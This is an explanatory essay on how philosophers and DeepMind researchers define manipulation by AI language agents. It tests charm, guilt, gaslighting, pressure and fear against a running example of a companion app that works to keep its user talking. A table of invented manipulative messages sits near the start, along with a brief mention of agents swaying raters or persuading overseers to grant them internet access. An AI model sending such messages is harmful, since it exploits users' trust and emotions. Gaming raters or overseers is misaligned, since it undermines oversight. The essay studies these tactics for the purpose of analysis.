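# Defining manipulation by AI: charm, guilt, gaslighting, pressure and fear as test cases

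## Seven tactics a language agent might use

Manipulation is a kind of influence over what another person (the target) thinks, feels or does. People usually contrast it with rational persuasion, which gives the target reasons and evidence to weigh, and with coercion, which uses force or a threat so strong that the target cannot reasonably refuse. Flattery, sulking, shaming and scaremongering seem to fall between the two. Philosophers disagree about which of them are manipulation, and about what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong. The same questions now arise for AI systems, because a chatbot that converses in ordinary language can flatter, shame or frighten its user.

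*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), by Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind, discusses manipulation by language agents, their term for AI systems that act only by producing text for a person to read. Most earlier work on AI safety had concerned systems that act for someone in the physical world. Text-only systems had received little attention, which they thought might be because researchers doubted that such systems could do serious harm. They warned in particular that a system might steer the people who rate its answers into rating them higher, or talk a human overseer into giving it more freedom, such as open access to the internet.

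More personal conversations have since become common. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 10% of US adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University asked more broadly about social, emotional and personal uses, and found that 27% of adult internet users use chatbots in these ways. Of that group, 31% consider their chatbot a friend and 39% occasionally tell it things they would not tell other people.

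Kenton and colleagues list seven things a language agent might do when a human wants to do A and the agent wants the human to do B. For the agent, "wants" can simply mean that it has an objective, a score that its training pushes it to raise, and that the score is higher if the human does B.

The table gives an invented message for each tactic. In all seven, a woman called Petra is using a companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or confidant. She has just typed that she is about to drive to her sister's for the evening. A is going to her sister's, and B is staying at home and chatting, which suits an app whose training rewards long conversations.

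| Tactic | What the agent does | Message to Petra |
|---|---|---|
| Charm | Compliments, praises or superficially sympathizes with the human | "You're the most thoughtful person I talk to, and you've had such a hard week. Stay in with me tonight?" |
| Guilt trip | Makes the human feel bad for preferring A | "I'd been looking forward to this all day. But go, if she matters more to you." |
| Belittling ("negging") | Makes the human feel bad about themselves, and implies that doing A confirms it | "Of course you're going. You never could say no to anyone, could you?" |
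| Peer pressure | Suggests that the human's friends would disapprove of A | "Your friends already complain that you vanish at weekends. They won't be impressed to hear you've gone off again." |
| Gaslighting | Makes the human doubt their own judgment, so that they rely on the agent's advice | "On Tuesday you told me you didn't want to go. You do get muddled about these things. Let me decide this one: stay in." |
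| Threat to withdraw | Threatens to stop interacting if the human does not do B | "If you go tonight, don't expect me to be here when you want to talk tomorrow." |
| Playing on fears | Works on the human's fear of some aspect of A | "Forty minutes on that road in the dark? People die on it, you know." |

Suppose the evening is ordinary. The road is dry, Petra is rested and sober, her friends have no opinion about the visit, and she said nothing on Tuesday about wanting to stay at home. The messages still have little in common. Every word of the one about the road may be true. The gaslighting message depends on a remark Petra never made. The charming one gives no reason for or against the drive, and the threat would be a threat even if the app couldn't carry it out.

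### Where the list came from

Kenton and colleagues took their examples from Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, a 2018 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that he last revised in March 2026. In Noggle's example, Tonya plans to do Y, but Irving wants her to do X. Irving has tried giving her reasons, without success, and he may be unwilling to use force or coercion. Noggle lists ten tactics Irving could still use. Seven of them reappear in the DeepMind paper in almost the same order, along with the everyday names "guilt-trip", "negging", "peer pressure" and "gaslighting". Noggle calls the threat to withdraw "emotional blackmail", and his version is broader because it includes sulking or becoming unpleasant to be around as well as ending the friendship.

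The DeepMind group left out three of the ten tactics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Irving might exaggerate the advantages of X and the drawbacks of Y, put Tonya into an emotional state that makes X seem more appropriate than it really is, or do her a small favour before asking so that she feels obliged to agree. The current entry lists nagging instead of the favour. But the favour appears in both the winter 2018 and summer 2022 editions, and the DeepMind group worked from the summer 2020 edition, so they almost certainly never saw nagging on the list.

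They do not explain their omissions. Exaggeration is close to deception, which they treat separately, and inducing a misleading emotional state overlaps with guilt and fear. The omission of favours is harder to explain. A chatbot constantly does small favours for its users, and it would be hard to tell from the text alone which of them serve to create a debt. Nagging would also suit the medium, since software can send notifications indefinitely.

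The DeepMind version also omits the failed attempt at persuasion. Irving turns to his tactics after giving reasons has failed, whereas the language agent may never have offered Petra a reason.

Neither Noggle nor the DeepMind group regards the list as settled. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noggle allows that some readers will reject some of the items, and that the verdict may depend on details he has not specified. If Y is seriously immoral, perhaps Irving does not manipulate Tonya by making her feel guilty about preferring it. Noggle adds that a well-supported theory of manipulation, if we had one, might lead us to revise our judgments about particular tactics. Kenton and colleagues likewise allow that if the human wants to do something dangerous, perhaps playing on their fears should not count as manipulation. This might apply to Petra if her road were covered in ice.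 In both examples the situation seems to warrant the emotion, guilt about a wrong or fear of a danger, and that seems to be why the label is in doubt.

### Between rational persuasion and coercion

An app that wanted to keep Petra at home could also have used rational persuasion: "The forecast has freezing rain from nine o'clock, and you told me your tyres are worn. You could drive over tomorrow morning." Petra can check the forecast, decide how much it matters to her, and leave anyway without any penalty from the app. If the app had instead threatened to send everything she had ever told it to her employer if she left, that would have been coercion, or close to it. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, put the threshold for coercion at incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them.

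The entry takes its main example of the middle ground between persuasion and coercion from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's 1986 history of informed consent. A patient needs a drug, and his doctor could persuade or coerce him into taking it. Instead, she lets him see that refusing will upset her. The patient is intimidated. He isn't persuaded that the drug is the best course, but he agrees because doing so seems likely to make for a better relationship with her. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. The three call such in-between cases manipulation. Joel Feinberg similarly arranged ways of getting people to act along a spectrum of force, from outright compulsion through coercion to manipulation, persuasion, enticement and simple requests.

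A single scale of force suits the guilt trip and the threat to withdraw quite well, but not gaslighting, because the gaslighting message misleads Petra about what she said and how much she can trust herself while hardly pressuring her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Sapir Handelman addresses this by adding further dimensions, one of which runs from rational persuasion to outright lying.

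A good deal of influence is neither persuasion nor coercion, yet hardly anyone would call it manipulation. A candidate who dresses up for a job interview influences the interviewer by something other than reasons, since one smart outfit is poor evidence of what the candidate is like from day to day, but it would be odd to accuse the candidate of manipulation. Similarly, someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks another person to imagine being on the receiving end, and may be appealing to feelings more than to facts. If these cases are innocent, manipulation cannot be defined as all influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion.

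"Nudges" are a disputed case. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the term for subtle, non-coercive influences built into a decision to help people choose better. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation if a surgeon tells them that 90% of patients survive it than if the surgeon says that 10% die. Some defenders of nudging argue that the surgeon has to present the figure one way or the other, so choosing the more helpful way is not manipulation. Noggle replies in a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Jones cannot avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded subway car, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, language agents have to choose an order and an emphasis for what they tell people, but this does not show that any particular choice is free of manipulation.

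### Two separate questions

Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes two questions that a theory of manipulation has to answer. The identification question is which forms of influence count as manipulation. The evaluation question is when manipulation is wrong, and why.

Few philosophers like to try to answer both questions at once by defining manipulation as wrongful influence, much as "murder" means wrongful homicide. Allen Wood argues that moral argument goes better when a word such as "manipulation" refers to objective facts about a situation, which can then serve as reasons for condemning it. If manipulation meant wrongful influence, we would have to decide whether the guilt trip wronged Petra before we could say whether it manipulated her, and the word would add nothing to the complaint.

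Keeping the questions separate leaves room for justified manipulation. In the entry's example, Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an interrogator who manipulates her into revealing where it is. Almost nobody thinks he should have let the bomb go off. Some philosophers explain this by saying that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong to some extent, though other reasons may outweigh it. Others say it is only prima facie wrong, meaning that there is a presumption against it, but in some situations the presumption falls away and the manipulation is not wrong at all. If Irving has an honest method that would work equally well, he has a moral reason to prefer it on the first view, but not on the second if the presumption has fallen away. Marcia Baron combines the two views, holding that some manipulation is not wrong at all and the rest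 is wrong to an extent that other considerations can outweigh.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives most space to three explanations of what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong: it harms the target, it undermines the target's autonomy, or it treats the target as a device to operate. Harm cannot be the full explanation, since most people think manipulation can be wrong even when it benefits the target. The autonomy explanation also has critics, including Sarah Buss, who points out that a manipulator usually leaves the target to make her own choice.

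How someone defines manipulation limits what they can say about whether it is wrong, and vice versa. If manipulation is all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and is always wrong, then nobody may ever influence anyone except by reasons, or conceivably by coercion. It would be wrong for a job candidate to wear a good suit to impress an interviewer. More generally, the wider the definition, the weaker the presumption that whatever falls under it is wrong. Shlomo Cohen accepts this consequence. He counts much of the tact with which people put one another at ease as manipulation, and concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad.

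Kenton and colleagues made a similar trade-off for practical reasons. Their three-part definition is deliberately broad, and they take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong. They would rather know about every instance, including those that benefit the human, and then decide whether to act.

Their example of the person in danger can therefore be read in two ways. Suppose again that the road is icy and the app frightens Petra into staying at home. A defender of the app might say that it did not manipulate her, because her fear fitted the danger, or that it did manipulate her and was right to. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, the second defence, unlike the first, requires the app to have tried giving her the weather forecast before frightening her.

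## How philosophers and AI researchers define manipulation

Whether the app manipulates Petra when it frightens her off an icy road depends on the definition of manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sorts most of the proposals into three groups. According to the bypass account, manipulation gets around the target's reasoning, for instance by staying hidden. According to the trickery account, it leads the target into a faulty mental state, which may be a false belief, an emotion that does not fit the facts, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. According to the pressure account, it makes refusing worse for the target, but not by enough to amount to coercion. Each account covers some of the seven tactics and misses others, and the DeepMind group responded by counting influence as manipulation if it fits any of the three.

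### Influence that goes around reasoning

Subliminal advertising, as people commonly imagine it, is the simplest example of bypassed reasoning. A message urging viewers to drink Coke appears too briefly for anyone to notice, and some viewers buy a Coke without thinking about it. Real subliminal messages almost certainly have no such strong effect, but if they did, most people would call them manipulative. The philosopher Eric Cave describes a related kind of influence, "motive manipulation", which works on motives the target is not conscious of. He does not claim that all manipulation works this way.

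If manipulation had to bypass deliberation completely, very little would count as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that none of Irving's ten tactics removes Tonya's deliberation completely. Petra also thinks about the road when the app mentions deaths on it. Defenders of the bypass account therefore tend to make the weaker claim that the influence escapes the target's conscious attention, so she cannot weigh it.

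*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an influential version of this view. It defines manipulation as "hidden influence", or more fully as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the target is not conscious of it and could not easily become conscious of it, even by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Deception is a special case, as when someone who wants their partner to clean the house falsely says that the partner's mother is coming to visit.

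The view explains why people who discover that someone has manipulated them feel "played", in the paper's word. They learn that they misunderstood their own motives, whereas a person who hands over a wallet at knifepoint resents the threat but knows exactly why she did it. The view also makes it fairly clear which nudges are manipulative. A nutrition label is not manipulative, since it works by getting people to stop and think. A cafeteria that puts the healthy food at eye level plausibly is, because the arrangement works outside the customer's awareness and exploits a bias. Susser and colleagues add that the arrangement may still be justified.

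Some of the most familiar kinds of manipulation are done openly. A teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide the nagging or the aim. Barnhill's workshop draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* describes Janice, who has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father thinks she should save the money, so he tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice may know exactly what her father is doing and how, and still give in.

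Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly guilt-trip or tempt others have usually tried to hide what they were doing and failed. They argue that once the target notices the influence, it becomes one more thing she can take into account. On this view, Janice's father did not succeed in manipulating her, even though she cancelled. That is hard to accept, because noticing the guilt trip did not enable Janice to set it aside, and her father made so little effort to hide it that it seems wrong to say he tried and failed.

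The view that only the manipulator's intentions have to stay hidden fits some cases but not others. Radim Belohrad argues that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield argues that they keep their intentions deniable. Janice's father fits this well enough, since he talks about danger when his real worry is money. The nagging teenager doesn't, and neither do adolescents who press a friend to smoke, because everyone involved knows what they want him to do.

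Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects to the hidden-influence view because manipulation can be visible and hidden influence can be harmless. Some websites make subscribing quick and cancelling long and tiresome, a design known as a "roach motel". Customers see exactly what is happening and often stay subscribed anyway. Hidden influence is often harmless when it triggers the mental shortcuts that much ordinary thinking depends on and nobody consciously notices. Klenk also objects on moral grounds. If manipulation is hidden by definition, exposing it is enough to end it, which suggests teaching victims to be more alert when it would be fairer to regulate the people responsible. A companion app could state on every screen that it is designed to keep users talking and still use guilt trips.

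### Influence other than by reasons

The philosopher Joseph Raz described how manipulation can bypass reason without secrecy. He wrote that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". One definition based on this is that manipulation brings non-rational influences into the target's deliberation. This covers open guilt trips, but it is too broad, because it also covers a job candidate's smart suit and many appeals to the Golden Rule. Barnhill adds the case of someone who asks for a date in a cute, flirtatious way, which need not be manipulative. Klenk adds the case of testimony, since people accept a great deal from a source they trust without consciously reasoning about it, and nobody thinks that a trustworthy source manipulates them by telling them things.

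A defender might reply that emotions are part of reason, so an appeal to emotion can be a kind of rational persuasion. Appeals to the Golden Rule would then not count as manipulation. But we would still need a way to tell which appeals to emotion are manipulative, and, as Noggle observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to provide one.

Several philosophers have therefore dropped the idea that manipulation goes around reason and say that it damages it. In the most developed version, Massimo Renzo's, the manipulator intentionally interferes with the target's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Well-meant manipulation can work in the second way. If the road is icy and the app keeps Petra at home by hinting that her sister would rather not see her,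 Petra does what she has reason to do, but not because of the ice. In Renzo's view, manipulation uses the target's ability to reason against her. The difficulty is to say which reasons count. A person's moral reasons, her interests and the reasons she believes she has can all differ, and interfering with her response to one set may not affect her response to the others.

### Trickery

Shakespeare's Iago is the standard example for the trickery account. He poses as Othello's friend but wants to destroy him. Among other tricks, he leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious. Iago never threatens Othello, and Othello reasons throughout about what he thinks he knows. By the end, Iago has led him into false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions.

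In a 1996 paper, Noggle generalized from cases of this kind. He compared beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that a manipulator adjusts. Each has ideals that people try to live up to. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to whatever is most relevant to the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to make them fall short of these ideals. Lying is one example, because a liar tries to create a false belief, but a manipulator can also try to make someone feel excessive guilt or dwell on a trivial detail.

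This gives the trickery account a way to distinguish manipulative appeals to emotion from innocent ones. In Noggle's example, which Barnhill quotes, you vividly describe starving children in Rwanda to someone to make him sad enough to give their suffering the importance you think it deserves. You have not given him an argument, but you have not manipulated him either, because you were trying to bring his feelings closer to the ideal. Noggle calls this non-rational counselling. The same method of influence can therefore be manipulative or innocent, depending on whether the influencer is trying to move the person away from the ideal or toward it.

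Barnhill tests the idea on pairs of similar cases. In the companion to the Brazil story, Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Her father again spends the weekend making her feel guilty, telling her that she did wrong and should return the money, and she returns it. This is not manipulation, because guilt is an appropriate response to embezzling, though not to taking a holiday. In another pair, someone selling a house bakes cookies before an open house, knowing that the smell will make visitors more inclined to bid, and a baker sets fresh cookies in an open window. A nice smell is a good reason to buy cookies, but a house's smelling nice that day is a poor reason to buy the house.

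Barnhill also thinks that Noggle's definition covers too much. Secretly drugging Janice until she agreed with her father would leave her thinking badly, but Barnhill would not call it manipulation, since it does not work directly on Janice's beliefs, desires or emotions. She would not call simple lying manipulation either, although Noggle does. Appeals to self-interest are another problem. In one of Barnhill's fictional cases, Karl Rove advises President George W. Bush that invading Iraq will help him get re-elected, and this moves Bush, who wants to be re-elected. That is a terrible motive for a war, but Rove has only given him information and advice. Barnhill therefore adds that the target must fall short of an ideal in a way that is typically against the target's interests, or likely to be in the circumstances.

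The word "typically" allows manipulation to benefit its target. In another of Barnhill's cases, a stubborn patient refuses his heart medicine until a nurse flirtatiously asks whether he is going to make her beg, and he smiles and takes it. Barnhill calls this manipulation even though the medicine greatly lowers his risk of another heart attack. Responding to flirtation in that way does not usually benefit people, although it benefited him. On this view, an app that used the same sort of charm to keep Petra off an icy road would also be manipulating her, even though it was protecting her.

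In 1995, Claudia Mills argued that a manipulator knowingly gives someone bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. This definition fits a gaslighting message that supports its advice with a remark Petra never made. It fits the house seller less well because, as Barnhill points out, the smell of cookies is not a reason, good or bad, and the seller does not offer it as one.

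Mills and Noggle agree that what matters is whether the manipulator thinks the reason is bad or the mental state is faulty. Jason Hanna argues that it must actually be faulty. The two views differ about cases where the manipulator is mistaken. Suppose that Petra's friend sincerely but wrongly believes that her road has iced over, and frightens her into staying at home. On Hanna's view the friend manipulates her, because her fear does not fit the dry road. On Mills and Noggle's view he does not, because he tried to give her a fear he thought was sensible. Now suppose that Othello's wife really had been unfaithful and Iago did not know it. Othello's belief would be true, but Iago would have done everything he does in the play, and it would be strange to say that he was not a manipulator just because what he told Othello happened to be true.

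Both versions have some support in how people talk. Barnhill's workshop draft refers to the manipulator's own ideals. Her 2014 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes, refers only to "ideals", and she suggested in the same publication that ordinary usage is inconsistent about whose ideals count. The choice matters more for a chatbot than for Iago, because it is much less clear that a chatbot has a view about which of its user's fears are sensible.

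Whichever version is right, the account leaves out tactics that involve no trick. If Petra's friends really would disapprove of her going, the app can pressure her by saying so without making her believe anything false. A threat to stop talking to her can also be sincere. Michael Cholbi suggests extending the account: repeated temptation may wear down a person's resistance until she forms an intention that does not reflect her considered values, and perhaps that intention is itself faulty. This might cover nagging, but it does not obviously cover a single plain threat.

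### Pressure

The best examples for the pressure account are threats, nagging and peer pressure, which fall between coercion and persuasion on Feinberg's spectrum of force. Feinberg drew the line between forcing people to act and merely getting them to act somewhere in the range covered by manipulation and persuasion, so he did not place manipulation wholly on one side of that line.

According to Kligman and Culver, an attempt to influence someone becomes manipulative when its main aim shifts from convincing him in good faith that the action makes sense by his own judgment to engineering his agreement. The manipulator does this by deliberately putting pressure on motives that will yield to it. The doctor who lets her patient see that a refusal would upset her may have stopped trying to convince him that he needs the drug.

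Pressure cannot be the whole of manipulation, because Iago manipulates Othello without attaching any penalty to trusting Desdemona. Most philosophers who discuss manipulative pressure accept this. They hold that non-coercive pressure is sufficient for manipulation but leave room for other kinds, and Noggle warns in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that it is somewhat artificial to present their view as a theory of all manipulation. Faden and Beauchamp, for example, also recognize what they call psychological manipulation, which changes a person's mind by processes other than those involved in understanding.

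Even the claim that pressure is sufficient for manipulation is open to question. A library that fines people for returning books late uses a small cost to change their behavior, but nobody would call that manipulation. Barnhill gives another counterexample. You and a stranger grab the same coat at a clearance sale. The stranger glares and says, "Let it go, or you'll be sorry!" You don't believe he will hurt you, but you feel intimidated and let go. Barnhill calls this intimidation, not manipulation. She draws on the political theorist Robert Goodin, who distinguishes manipulation, which undermines resistance, from other kinds of influence, which overcome it. If she is right, the threat to withdraw is a harder case than it looks, because a blunt threat to end a friendship openly states what the other person will lose and doesn't undermine their resistance secretly or gradually.

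### Attempts to unite the accounts

The simplest way to cover both Iago and the nagging teenager is to define manipulation as a list of alternatives. Joel Rudinow did this in 1978, in one of the earliest philosophical analyses of manipulation. He first proposed that someone attempts to manipulate another person if they try to influence that person's behaviour by deception, by pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness that is supposed to leave the target unable to resist. His final definition therefore mentions only deception and playing on a supposed weakness. It correctly excludes the library's fines, which do not target anyone's particular weakness.

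In Rudinow's example, as Barnhill retells it, a man called Jones is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife appears in a see-through nightie and begins to seduce him. He accuses her of doing it only to keep him at home, and she admits it at once. She has no real interest in sex that evening, and she knows that he knows this. There is no deception and hardly any threat, but she is playing on a desire that people commonly regard as a weakness. Barnhill finds the idea that manipulation plays on a weakness close to the everyday notion. Flattery plays on vanity or insecurity, and a guilt trip may play only on tender-heartedness.

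Another of Rudinow's cases suggests that people can be manipulated without anyone affecting their state of mind. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to the hospital and asks for him to be admitted. The psychiatrist realises that he is pretending, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him at the officer's request. It seems natural to say that the man manipulated both of them, though he deceived only the officer. Mills reserves the word for influence on the target's mind, which would exclude what he did to the psychiatrist. A chatbot that only produces text will mostly have to influence its user's mind, as the man influenced the officer's, but an app can also change its user's situation, for instance by locking a conversation she wants to keep.

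Patricia Greenspan thinks manipulation is partly coercion and partly deception. Many real cases do combine the two, as when someone applies peer pressure and exaggerates how much the peers will mind. But it is easy to imagine cases that involve only one, such as peer pressure with no false belief or misdirection with no pressure.

A definition that joins two unlike things with "or" does not identify what they have in common. Klenk adds that it has the faults of its parts. If "hidden influence" covers too many innocent cases, then so does "hidden influence, or pressure, or trickery". Such a definition also gives designers no single thing to prevent. A notice that discloses an influence may stop it from being hidden without removing a penalty for refusing.

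In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle proposes that every form of ordinary manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state. Pressure, he argues, induces akrasia, or weakness of will, in which the target gives in against her own judgment about what it would be best to do. For example, a parent decides that her son should not have a new phone, and still thinks so when she buys him one after his fortieth request. Her mistake is acting against her judgment, since she believes nothing false about the phone. By contrast, it is usually not a mistake to take a library fine into account.

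Shlomo Cohen doubts that manipulative pressure works through weakness of will, and Noggle himself writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it remains to be seen whether the claim is convincing. The claim runs into trouble with the patient who takes his drug to improve his relationship with his doctor. If the relationship is worth that much to him, he has acted on his own best judgment and his will has not failed. Noggle would then have to deny that the doctor manipulated him, or find some other mistake the patient made. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies scheduled a debate between Noggle and Cohen for the journal's September 2026 issue, with commentaries by four other philosophers to follow in March 2027.

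Marcia Baron looks for the common element of manipulation in the manipulator's character. She suggests that manipulativeness is the vice of trying too hard, or in the wrong ways, to influence what other people do. Someone at the opposite extreme won't try to stop a person from driving home drunk. On this view, an app could be at fault for saying too little to a user in danger. But the definition also covers excesses of influence that aren't manipulation, such as coercion, or continuing to offer someone sound arguments after she has asked you to stop. Klenk proposes a narrower fault, indifference to whether an influence reveals reasons to the target.

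### Manipulation without a definition

Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the search for a definition may be hopeless. She lists many conditions related to manipulation, including shrewdness, subtlety, deceptiveness, ulterior motives, playing on non-rational impulses and making it awkward to say no. No single condition is necessary or sufficient. Some combinations amount to manipulation and others do not, but nobody can say exactly which. She calls this combinatorial vagueness. Barnhill finds the idea tempting and writes that she intends to fall back on it when her audience raises many counterexamples to her own account.

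Cohen defends a more elaborate version in his 2025 book on the concept and ethics of manipulation. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, whose instances resemble central examples to varying degrees. His central metaphor is operating a person like a mechanism, and how well it fits depends on several features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists these as the intention to influence someone in this way, getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lack of transparency, unwanted effects on the target, and departure from what people would expect in the situation. Most of these features come in degrees, as does manipulation itself, which has no sharp boundary.

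This fits Cohen's view that manipulation is not inherently bad. If the central examples are extreme, they can make milder forms of manipulation seem worse than they are. But the cluster view gives less help where people disagree. Two people can accept every item on Cohen's list, agree about all the facts of Petra's evening, and still disagree about whether the resemblance is close enough to count as manipulation.

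Others are not convinced that the concept is indefinable, but doubt that defining it matters much. Barnhill herself thought in 2022 that in applied ethics it is often more important than defining manipulation to identify the feature that makes people complain of it, and then ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. Sophie Gibert holds that important moral questions about manipulation do not need a definition, and Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate one is enough for the law.

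### The three-part definition

Kenton and colleagues needed something that researchers could apply to an AI system, so they could not wait for the philosophers to agree. They cite Rudinow and follow his method, but include all three accounts. By their definition, a language agent's communication is manipulative if:

1. a person takes in something the agent has produced, and
2. the person's response
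   - (a) is to the agent's advantage, and
   - (b) has at least one of these causes:
     - (i) the influence went around the person's rational deliberation,
     - (ii) the person has ended up in a faulty mental state, or
     - (iii) the agent is putting pressure on the person by attaching a cost to refusal.

The first clause and the opening of the second imply that an act is manipulation only if it succeeds. If Petra reads the guilt trip and drives to her sister's anyway, the app has tried to manipulate her and failed. Barnhill also thinks that "manipulate" is a success verb, whereas Noggle's 1996 account was about attempts. If manipulation requires success, we can't identify it from a transcript of the app's messages alone, because we would also have to know what Petra did and why.

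Clause (a) requires the response to benefit the agent, normally by raising its score on its objective. This distinguishes manipulation that the objective rewards from mere error. No clause requires the agent to intend anything.

The three causes in clause (b) raise the older disputes again. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what counts as bypassing rational deliberation, but they do not choose between the hidden-influence reading and any other. If it means bypassing conscious deliberation, even the honest weather forecast might qualify when Petra takes the app's word for it, which is Klenk's point about testimony. They also do not say whether a mental state has to be faulty or whether it is enough that the agent believes it is. And they leave out Barnhill's condition about the target's interests, so influence that leads someone into a faulty state can count as manipulation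 even if such states usually benefit her.

The wording about pressure covers only penalties that come from the agent. A threat to stop talking to Petra clearly meets this condition, but in the peer-pressure message any penalty would come from her friends. Since the friends have no opinion about the visit, the message counts as manipulation through the false belief it gives her. If they did disapprove, and she stayed at home because of what they would think, it would be much harder to say which of the three causes was at work.

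Kenton and colleagues admit that the definition is still too broad. It covers a joke that works by making listeners briefly believe something false, a story that plays on their emotions, and any entertainment with an unexpected twist. It also covers graphic health warnings about smoking, which may only benefit people. They suggest that the definition might exclude some of the entertainment if the agent makes clear that it is entertaining people. They accept the other cases because they don't want to miss harmful ones.

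Klenk objects that a definition this broad obscures what manipulation is and burdens designers with too many requirements. The objection is fair if people treat the definition as a list of things to forbid, since a chatbot that complied could hardly tell a joke. It is weaker if they use the definition as Kenton and colleagues intended, to select cases for a closer look. Reviewing harmless cases would be a nuisance, but selecting a case does not mean judging it manipulative.

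Each of the three accounts suggests a question that can be asked about a possible case of manipulation. Is the influence hidden from the target, and if so, is the hidden part the attempt, the method or the aim? Does she end up with a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention, and by whose standard is it faulty? Does refusing make her worse off, and if so, who causes that? The words of a message are seldom enough to answer these questions. Klenk gives the example of "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a manipulative guilt trip or an ordinary remark to someone who has made a promise.

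## Charm, flattery and sympathy

Charm leads someone to do what a speaker asks because they have come to like the speaker or want to please them, without much regard to whether it is a good idea. Petra's app calls her the most thoughtful person it talks to, mentions her hard week and asks her to stay in. The app has charmed her if she stays in because the compliment has made her fond of it, but if she does so because the message reminds her how tired she is, the app has pointed out something relevant.

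### Why the definitions miss charm

Charm need not be hidden. Petra can read the compliment and may well guess why the app gave it. The patient who takes his heart medicine after the nurse flirts with him presumably knows why she is flirting, and still smiles. People probably underestimate how much a compliment sways them, so some charm is hidden, but on the hidden-influence view the rest would not be manipulation.

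Charm need not create a false belief either, since Petra may really be thoughtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry groups "charm offensives" with peer pressure, nagging and emotional blackmail, as tactics that do not seem to involve trickery. The pressure account can explain the other three, because each makes refusing unpleasant. Charm makes agreeing pleasant, and if Petra goes to her sister's she loses nothing she had before the compliment. (If she would feel bad about disappointing someone so kind, the charm has become something closer to a guilt trip.)

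This makes charm the hardest of the seven tactics for the three-part definition to cover. Kenton and colleagues list it first and acknowledge that the trickery account leaves it out. If charm also imposes no cost, only bypassed deliberation remains, and they do not define that. Besides, she may deliberate well. People often stay in because a friend would like their company, and pleasing a friend is a good reason to stay.

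Klenk's proposal, that manipulators are indifferent to whether their influence reveals reasons, seems to do better. It fits an app that praises Petra because praise keeps people talking. But it may also fit the job candidate in the smart suit, and Klenk does not think he looks like a manipulator.

It may be better to distinguish between kinds of charm. Insincere praise usually does create a false belief. Petra may come to believe that she is unusually thoughtful, or that the app has a high opinion of her. The second belief can be false even when the first is true, since a flatterer may happen to praise a virtue she really has. Either belief, if false, makes the praise manipulative on the trickery account.

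Sincere warmth can still be irrelevant to the choice. Petra's thoughtfulness has no bearing on whether she should visit her sister. Mills's definition, on which a manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones, doesn't fit this case well, because the app never claims that thoughtful people stay at home. Noggle's ideal for attention fits better. If Petra is absorbed in the compliment when she should be thinking about her sister, her attention is on the wrong thing, even though everything she believes is true.

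Ordinary politeness, such as "Have a lovely evening, and say hello to your sister", creates no false belief, because everybody knows that such phrases commit the speaker to very little. It also does not push Petra toward any decision.

### Charm between people

Sarah Buss argues that people manipulate and deceive one another all the time, and that this is "often quite benign and even valuable". She holds that manipulators usually leave the choice to the target, and she denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulation. Her main example is the cultivation of romantic love. Someone early in a courtship may hide his boredom with opera, time his compliments carefully and act more relaxed than he is. Few people would want all of this to disappear from their love lives.

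The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives two replies for those who think manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. The first is that a person with false beliefs may keep her values and her power to reason but be less able to achieve the ends she has chosen, which is a loss of autonomy of some kind. The second is that an autonomous person would consent to the manipulation that love requires, so that manipulation is not wrongful. Someone who gives the second reply accepts most of what Buss claims about courtship, but can still hold that wrongful manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy.

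Some manipulation is wrong even between people who are close. Noggle began his 1996 paper, *Manipulative Actions*, by observing that many of the wrongs people commonly do to friends and loved ones are forms of manipulation. *Sexual liberalism and seduction* argues that some seduction is always prima facie immoral, even without force, fraud or taking advantage of someone's desperate circumstances. Greenspan allows that autonomy is less central to small-scale personal relationships than elsewhere, though it still limits what people may do in them. In her view, manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship, which vary between relationships.

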